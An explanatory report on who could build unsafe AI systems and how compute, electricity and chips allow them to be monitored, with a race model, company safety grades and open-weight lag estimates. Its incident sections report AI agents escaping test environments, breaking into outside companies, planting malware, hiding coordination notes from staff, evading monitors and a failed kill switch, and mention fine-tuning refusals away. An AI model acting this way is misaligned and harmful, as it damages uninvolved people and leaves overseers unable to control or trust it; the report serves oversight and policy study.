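# Unsafe AI projects: who could build them, and how they could be monitored and stopped

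## What an advanced AI project needs and what ignoring safety means

An AI project is unsafe when the people running it build a powerful system without the precautions its dangers call for. Governments and researchers worry about systems that help criminals break into computer networks, guide novices towards biological weapons, or escape human control for good. Some careless projects are visible because a company sells the result, but others may run in secret inside a company or government. Whether outsiders can notice and restrain these projects depends a good deal on what they have to acquire, since chips, buildings and electricity leave traces that software and ideas mostly do not.

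### How developers make a model

These systems are general-purpose models, programs that can write text, produce computer code and do many other jobs. Developers train them using a method called deep learning instead of writing their rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the method. A model consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a computer feeds the model a huge number of examples and, whenever the model makes a mistake, adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

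A finished set of weights is a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it. Running a model, called inference, takes little computation per answer, though a company with a billion users still needs a great deal of hardware. Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples and costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Developers fine-tune their own models to make them useful and to make them refuse dangerous requests, but someone else with a copy can fine-tune the refusals away. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and do this.

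According to the same assessment, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from work done after the initial training and from extra computing when a model is used. The size of the initial training run is therefore a poorer guide to a model's abilities than it used to be, which matters for any rule that applies above a fixed amount of training.

### Chips, electricity, people and money

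In AI, "compute" means both computing work and the hardware that does it. Analysts usually measure the hardware against the H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. Developers also use many other chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, does this by dividing a chip's speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

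Computing work is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some 20,000 older Nvidia chips running for 90 to 100 days. That is a little over 40% of the work those chips could in theory have done in that time. At the same efficiency, and using 8-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s could do the same training in about a month, while sixteen would need about fifty years. Better algorithms have since reduced the compute that a given ability requires, but this gap is why a small group would start from somebody else's weights.

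Electricity use can be estimated from the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt (kW) per chip. At that rate 16 H100s draw about 16 kW, which is close to the 17.7 kW power budget that *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) gives for a rack of 16. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates that an H100 server draws about 10 kW, and that cooling and other site equipment add 20 to 50%. Sixteen chips fill two standard servers, so the whole installation needs between 24 and 30 kW, and 26 kW is a fair working figure.

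The entries in the table below range in size from a spare room to a whole company. The descriptions of the middle three sites come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the price of 16 chips comes from the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The Colossus figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), and the OpenAI total comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

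| Hardware | Electricity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 kW, or about 26 kW with cooling | Two servers, about $500,000 in 2025 |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | One 12-metre container |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | A building with the sort of chillers found on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | A building of about 2,000 square metres with an unusually large cooling plant |
| 200,000 chips | 300 MW | xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, with $7 billion of hardware |
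| 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 1,900 MW | Everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 |

The ratio of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent changes over time. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI work out at about 1.9 kW per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and about 1.1 kW two years later, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A monitor who uses an old ratio to estimate compute from electricity use will underestimate it.

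Few organisations own hardware on this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and just over 5% to Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch, including data, staff and compute, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

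Skilled people are scarce too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the researchers who matter to the most advanced work number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and in the tens of millions only if every software engineer is counted. Scher also expects AI systems to take over much, perhaps all, of the research, and copies of a program are harder to find than people.

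Anyone can copy data and algorithms without leaving a trace, so proposals for monitoring rely heavily on chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the reasons: advanced AI requires compute, large amounts of it are physically detectable, an authority can count it and withhold it, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The argument is good for large training runs but weaker for research. Scher cites an investigation which found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

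### What safety work consists of

Safety work usually begins with tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Testers try to find this out before release, and preferably earlier. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records this, but also warns that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

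The next layer is safeguards against misuse. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious customers. These safeguards have improved, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

A separate body of work examines whether a model deceives the people it works for, or pursues a task by means they would forbid, even when no user intends harm. This has become harder to check because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party.

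Because the checks may miss something, a careful developer also contains any model it does not yet trust by limiting which computers, accounts and networks the model can reach. It protects the weights against thieves and disloyal staff, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's monitoring and strip out its safeguards. It also decides in advance which findings would lead it to halt training or release, gives someone the authority to act on them, and makes sure that the off switch works.

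Neglect is a matter of degree, because no developer does all of this perfectly and few do none of it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, but most of the commitments in such documents remain voluntary. A company can test thoroughly for biological risks and still guard its model weights badly. It can also, mostly for commercial reasons, run every test on its list in a week when the work needs two months. The same lapse matters more as the model grows more capable. Secrecy is a different fault from carelessness, although the two are often discussed together. A secret government laboratory might contain its models better than any company does, but nobody outside could tell whether it did.

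### Four kinds of project

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a covert state project, an established AI organisation, and academics or others with modest means. For oversight, it helps to divide the established organisations by whether the dangerous model is on the market, because outsiders see very different things in each case.

A company that openly skimps on safety is the easiest to watch. Anyone can buy access to its models and test them, read its safety documents, and notice when there are none. But outsiders cannot see the company's unpublished tests or how well it guards its weights.

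Secret models inside a known company are hard to detect because outsiders can estimate how much hardware the company has but cannot see what it is used for. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its compute over the year went to research and training. Epoch AI also estimates that a developer with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time, so an undisclosed model of that size would go unnoticed among its ordinary research. The cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many its customer uses, but not necessarily what for.

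A covert state programme may hide even its hardware. Scher imagines one with secret data centres and strong security that inspectors don't know exists, and notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Outsiders might see construction, power lines or unexplained chip purchases, but these would not reveal the programme's purpose or its precautions. Public records are also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues used company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other open sources to list some 500 machines, which they estimate make up 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Most of the rest is presumably ordinary commercial hardware that was never announced, so the gap is not evidence of secret programmes, but the list can't rule them out either.

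The small group that modifies an open-weight model needs the least. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would let anyone keep together outside monitored sites, fit in two servers and cost about as much as a house. Outsiders can see which models are available for download and can examine a modified version if the group publishes it, but they cannot see what happens on a private machine. The original developer cannot recall the weights. Scher expects researchers trying to advance the frontier with such modest means to make slow progress, if any, but removing a model's safeguards takes much less work.

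### An early attempt to count the projects

Before the present industry took shape, Baum (2017) tried to identify every active project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, he searched journals, conference proceedings, project websites, news articles and the rest of the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were not active on safety. His employer, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, called the count a lower bound.

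It was rather low. Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise and added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries. They also found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the first survey had missed 25, or more than a third. Nineteen of the 25 had been publicly visible at the time. The other six had not, some perhaps because they were in "stealth mode", working privately before a launch as start-ups often do.

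Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted projects into those with dedicated safety efforts, those that acknowledged the problem without working on it, those that dismissed it, and those for which they found no information about safety. This sensibly treats neglect as a matter of degree, but the grades are based on public statements. In the headline results, projects that said nothing about safety were counted as not engaged, along with those that dismissed it.

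The survey had other limits. The surveyors searched mainly in English. They measured size mostly by staff rather than compute, and they counted a handful of hobbyists as one project, just as they did OpenAI. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, unless a group said it was trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually. Today's leading models are built with deep learning, so this rule excluded many groups that might have made an unexpected advance.

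Fitzgerald and colleagues reported no sign of any military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but added that such work might well be classified and was beyond the scope of their paper. Six projects had been hidden from public view in 2017, so they guessed that perhaps about six were hidden in 2020. But they knew of those six only because each had later put up a website, which a start-up looking for customers will do but a secret state programme will not.

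## Why developers cut safety work, and what their record shows

A developer who believes every warning about AI can still hurry, because tests, containment and monitoring take time and computing power, and a rival that does less of this work may finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model of such a race to work out when it is most dangerous and what would make it less so.

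### A race that the fastest team wins

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and switches on its AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everybody. Only the winner's AI runs, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

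A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when μ is 4, it can gain up to four times as much from skill.

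Suppose two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) race with μ = 1, and neither knows how good either team is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and there is no disaster. But a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. It also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until the gain and loss balance, at a safety level of s = μ/(en), here one half. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all wins are now disasters, so each can expect half as much from the race as it could if both took full precautions.

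Game theorists call this resting point a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues also found the equilibrium for teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones take more care. If everyone's capability is public, the best team sets its safety at its lead over the second-best team, divided by e. (Safety stops at 1 in every case.) Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

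| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Less hostility between teams always reduces the danger, as does a technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. Extra teams nearly always increase it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against a large field.

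A more surprising result is that teams take the fewest risks when they don't know who is ahead. A team that knows it is behind also knows that it has to take risks to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will take more risks to stay in front. A monitor that published how close each developer was to its rivals might therefore speed up the race it was trying to restrain, which is a reason to keep some findings confidential. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

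The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single prize and a single finish line, and its teams know exactly what risk they run. Safety does nothing for a team except slow it down. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators.

### Rewards for caution

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) includes these missing institutions in its analysis. A company whose product injures people may lose customers, pay damages or face new regulation, so caution can be profitable. Where these incentives are too weak, developers may still cooperate. Askell and colleagues think this is more likely when developers trust one another, all of them gain a lot from responsible development and lose a lot without it, a careful developer loses little if others cheat, and a developer who cheats gains little. They argue that people often overestimate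 how far developers' interests conflict.

Events in 2026 gave this reply some support. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, more than 1,100 employees of leading companies asked the US government to help build a way of slowing development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Staff can also put pressure on companies. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused some of its work. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had already left.

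But reputation and liability discourage careless work only when somebody can see it. A company that skimps on tests and has no accident looks like a careful one, and it gets to market sooner. A covert state programme has no customers to lose. And if a disaster costs more than a company is worth, a court can't make the company pay for all of it.

### Developers who see no danger

Both the race model and the case for cooperation are mostly about developers who understand the risk. Some developers think the risk is small, and the survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues had a separate category for projects that dismissed the problem. Politicians can hold the same view. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump considers fears about AI overblown. A person can evidently doubt the risk and also want to win the race,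 as Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

They call for different remedies, though. A developer that cuts safety work only to keep up would slow down if it could be sure its rivals would too. One that sees no danger would skimp on safety even if it had no rivals, and has little reason to sign an agreement. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting the belief that developers can safely ignore the risks. This might work on people who have never looked at the evidence, but those with a lot of money at stake will be harder to persuade. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such people are sincere, but a monitor may not need to know.

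### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, is the fullest comparison of companies' safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 under 37 headings, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection of whistleblowers and responses to accidents. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves which evidence mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades. "Existential safety" in the table means preparation for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

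| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
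| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

These grades measure openness as well as safety. The institute worked mainly from public documents, could not verify what companies told it, and had too little information to assess how well they protect their model weights. A careful but secretive company could therefore score as badly as a careless one. The 37 headings include answering the survey and supporting a statement the institute organised in October 2025 against building superintelligence. Both fall under information sharing, so they can't explain the failing grades in other areas.

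DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no safety framework, a document explaining how a developer will handle dangerous abilities. Reviewers also found that leaders at Mistral, a French company, play down and sometimes dismiss the risks of the most advanced AI. Even the large American companies don't always report their tests on time. In 2025 Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and xAI did the same with Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

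Chinese developers are harder to grade because they work under binding national rules and government guidance and are less accustomed to publishing their own policies. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules to reduce the resulting bias. The reviewers gave Chinese companies some credit for the rules, but one called deference to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Of the three Chinese companies graded, Z.ai answered the survey and has some procedures for handling accidents, Alibaba Cloud published more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and DeepSeek gave reviewers very little to assess. The Index leaves out other Chinese developers, such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, so a developer's nationality looks like a poor guide to whether it neglects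 safety.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all promised in some form to pause if their models became too dangerous. These are among the better companies, and the clearest sign of the race is that all four have since weakened or dropped those promises. Some of the new wording makes a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for instance, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing under certain conditions. A company may reasonably think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. If every company thinks so, nobody stops, which is roughly where the two teams in the model ended up.

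### Break-ins during safety tests

OpenAI had serious accidents despite its relatively good grade. On 21 July 2026 it disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. For months beforehand, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had been leaving each other notes on a message board that staff did not know about. OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

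Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers had told its Claude models to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but there was one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into its database. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program on a public software site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified its victim as real. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

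At first Anthropic blamed the setup more than the models, which had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them finish the task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

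The company's checks also performed badly. Tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic's first search of its records missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records then found no others as bad. The company says its new system for blocking actions as they happen reliably catches such attacks. But another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because, like the model, it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real.

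Other developers had similar trouble. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office, describes how a Meta model hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project.

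The race model assumes that teams choose how safe to be, which only partly fits these accidents. Nobody at Anthropic chose to attack strangers' computers, and nobody yet knows how to test reliably for the behaviour that led Mythos 5 to do it. But the company admits that it might have prevented the break-ins by checking the internet connection beforehand and watching the logs in real time, neither of which required a scientific breakthrough. The number of accidents a company reports is also a poor basis for ranking it, because Anthropic found its break-ins by looking for them, and a company that never reads its logs would miss similar ones.

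### Pauses and the fears of staff

Soon after the Index criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for weakening their promises to pause, both companies paused. OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches a danger level it calls Critical, although the company's leaders may reject their internal safety group's advice. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as the reasons for slowing down.

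For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, while smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which is a real handicap in a race because it uses, by OpenAI's estimate, about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but at the end of August, Nolan reports, it disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

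OpenAI's new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment, and according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) the kill switch did not work. Later that week OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and within hours it announced a second pause. Training resumed on 1 October. In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

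The pauses cost OpenAI money and delayed its research, so they count against the view that companies will never give up speed for safety. But each company decided for itself when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again, and outsiders learned of these decisions from the company's announcements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs pacing that others can predict and verify.

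*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer think they can be safely released. Some believe the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous and Mills's report doesn't count the employees who hold these views, so it can't show how common the views are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so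 hurt the company.

Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but outsiders would see least of the most capable models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Companies already use their models internally before outsiders have finished testing them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had completed external tests only after its own staff had used the model widely for a period. None of the other eight companies disclosed how their external tests related to internal use.

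## Who could build a dangerous system outside the leading companies

An organisation without a leading company's staff and hardware has five ways to get a powerful model. It can train one from scratch, either in a single data centre or on chips spread across many sites. It can also start from an existing model by altering open weights, copying a stronger model's answers or stealing its weights. Training from scratch is slow and takes a lot of hardware. Starting from an existing model is much cheaper because another developer has already paid for the training, but it limits the project to models it can download, copy or steal.

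### Training from scratch

A project that trains its own model needs thousands of chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 45 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would take about 20,000 H100s. With cooling, they would draw 32 MW. The estimate assumes that the chips run for 740 days without a break at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so each contributes about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

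The number falls as algorithms improve. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the recent improvement at threefold a year, which means that each year a developer needs only a third as much compute for the same result. For a world in which a treaty restricts AI research, Rahman assumes an improvement of 1.5 times a year. Applied to Parshall's run, the two rates give these requirements:

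| Start of the run | H100s needed if algorithms improve 3× a year | Electricity at that rate | H100s needed if algorithms improve 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20,000 | 32 MW | 20,000 |
| In one year | 6,700 | 11 MW | 13,300 |
| In two years | 2,200 | 3.6 MW | 8,900 |
| In three years | 740 | 1.2 MW | 5,900 |

These figures assume that the improvement continues at the same rate, that the project knows the latest methods, and that those methods work as well on 740 chips as on 20,000. They cover only the initial training, not the work developers do afterwards. Every run still lasts about two years, so a project that starts with 740 chips in three years' time will finish about five years from now, while one that starts with 20,000 chips now will finish in about two.

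A two-year run also makes little sense when algorithms improve this fast. A project could wait a year, then train for a year with methods three times as good, and finish on the same day having done the equivalent of 50% more training. Rahman calculates that at present rates of progress in chips, algorithms and spending, no run is worth continuing for more than about four and a half months. The two-year limit comes from the treaty scenario, in which progress is slower. The figure of 20,000 H100s therefore applies to a project willing to take two years. One trying to win a race would need about 107,000 to do 10²⁷ FLOP in four and a half months.

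The leading companies will also keep advancing. At the rates Rahman uses, spending on the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold each year and the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold, so those runs use nearly five times as much compute each year, and algorithms improve as well. A latecomer with 740 chips would have an outdated model, but it would still be dangerous if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

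States and large companies can train a system from scratch now, and a known developer could hide such a run among its ordinary research. A small group of hobbyists couldn't afford to, because even 740 H100s would cost more than $20 million at the price given in the draft treaty, though a start-up or a very rich individual might be able to raise that much.

### Training on scattered chips

Developers normally keep their chips in one building because the chips have to exchange results after every step of training. DiLoCo, a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for a number of steps. The sites then compress their weight changes, exchange them, average them, and continue training from the average.

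The method works over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using it to train a model with 72 billion weights, in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. The paper reports that the model performs about as well as comparable models trained in data centres. Rahman counts this as the largest published run of its kind, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 2% of the computation used to train GPT-4. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes training a much smaller model on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, whose owners came and went over 40 days. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre.

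Nobody has shown that training across separate sites works at the scale of a leading model, so Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a determined developer could do with sites that are within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and connected at 100 megabits per second. The last column of the table below shows how much well-planned training in one place would produce an equally good model.

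| Training compute | Why it matters | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The draft treaty bans larger runs | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU safety rules apply above it | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's rules apply above it | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

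Large runs lose much of their value for two reasons. The copies of the model diverge as they train on different data, so averaging them wastes some of the work. Each site also has limited memory, which keeps the model too small for the amount of training it gets. In the last row, a developer spends $3.8 billion for roughly the result that GPT-4's compute could have produced in one data centre.

But that price depends heavily on assuming a slow connection. Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator with connections ten times as fast, and reached 10²⁶ FLOP with 298 small sites, which would cost about $240 million at Rahman's prices. Rahman thinks anyone spending this much on hardware could easily get a fast connection, so the lower figure is probably more accurate, provided the method works at this scale. But the experiments behind the simulator used at most 16 copies of a model.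 Rahman also assumes the developer has tens of trillions of unique pieces of text to train on, more than anyone has yet collected from the open web.

At 10²⁷ FLOP, memory becomes the main obstacle. Parshall's estimate rises to almost 34,000 sites if they stay within the treaty's memory limit, compared with about 1,300 without that limit.

A project needs more chips if it spreads them across many sites, so this makes sense only for somebody with plenty of money and a reason to avoid putting them in one large building. That could be a state hiding from inspectors or a company evading strict rules. Volunteers can openly pool their machines to train a modest model, but they can currently download a much better one.

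### Modifying an open-weight model

How dangerous a downloadable (open-weight) model can be depends on how far it trails the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag with an index that scores old and new models on one scale. Raschka matched each open-weight model to the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

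Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag will grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

How far open models lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. In hacking, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for a model released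 in June 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier ones.

These comparisons all use publicly available closed models. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so downloadable models are even further behind the best existing model, and outsiders can't measure how far. Still, when a product shows a dangerous new ability, defenders should expect a downloadable model to have it within about half a year.

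A small group doesn't always need to modify the model it downloads. AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into computers. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported stronger results from Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that users had not yet received, and the model used them to work out how to attack six releases of the browser, at costs of roughly $1,000.

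Hardware limits what a group can do with the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. Some other chips have more memory for the same speed, and a group can use a smaller model or accept a slower one, but training a model further takes more memory than running it. All four kinds of project can modify an open-weight model, and for a small group this is by far the easiest route. Removing refusals takes little computing, but adding abilities takes much more, as Moonshot's own work on Kimi shows.

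### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as Moonshot added training. The company traced the improvement to security-related material in its general data and to security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises. Before releasing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding exercises.

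Moonshot then tested the effect by giving the model real, recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on, and allowing three attempts to take control of each program. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the old Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3%. The removal therefore undid less than a fifth of the improvement. General programming skill seems to account for most of the rest, and Moonshot could hardly remove that without ruining the product.

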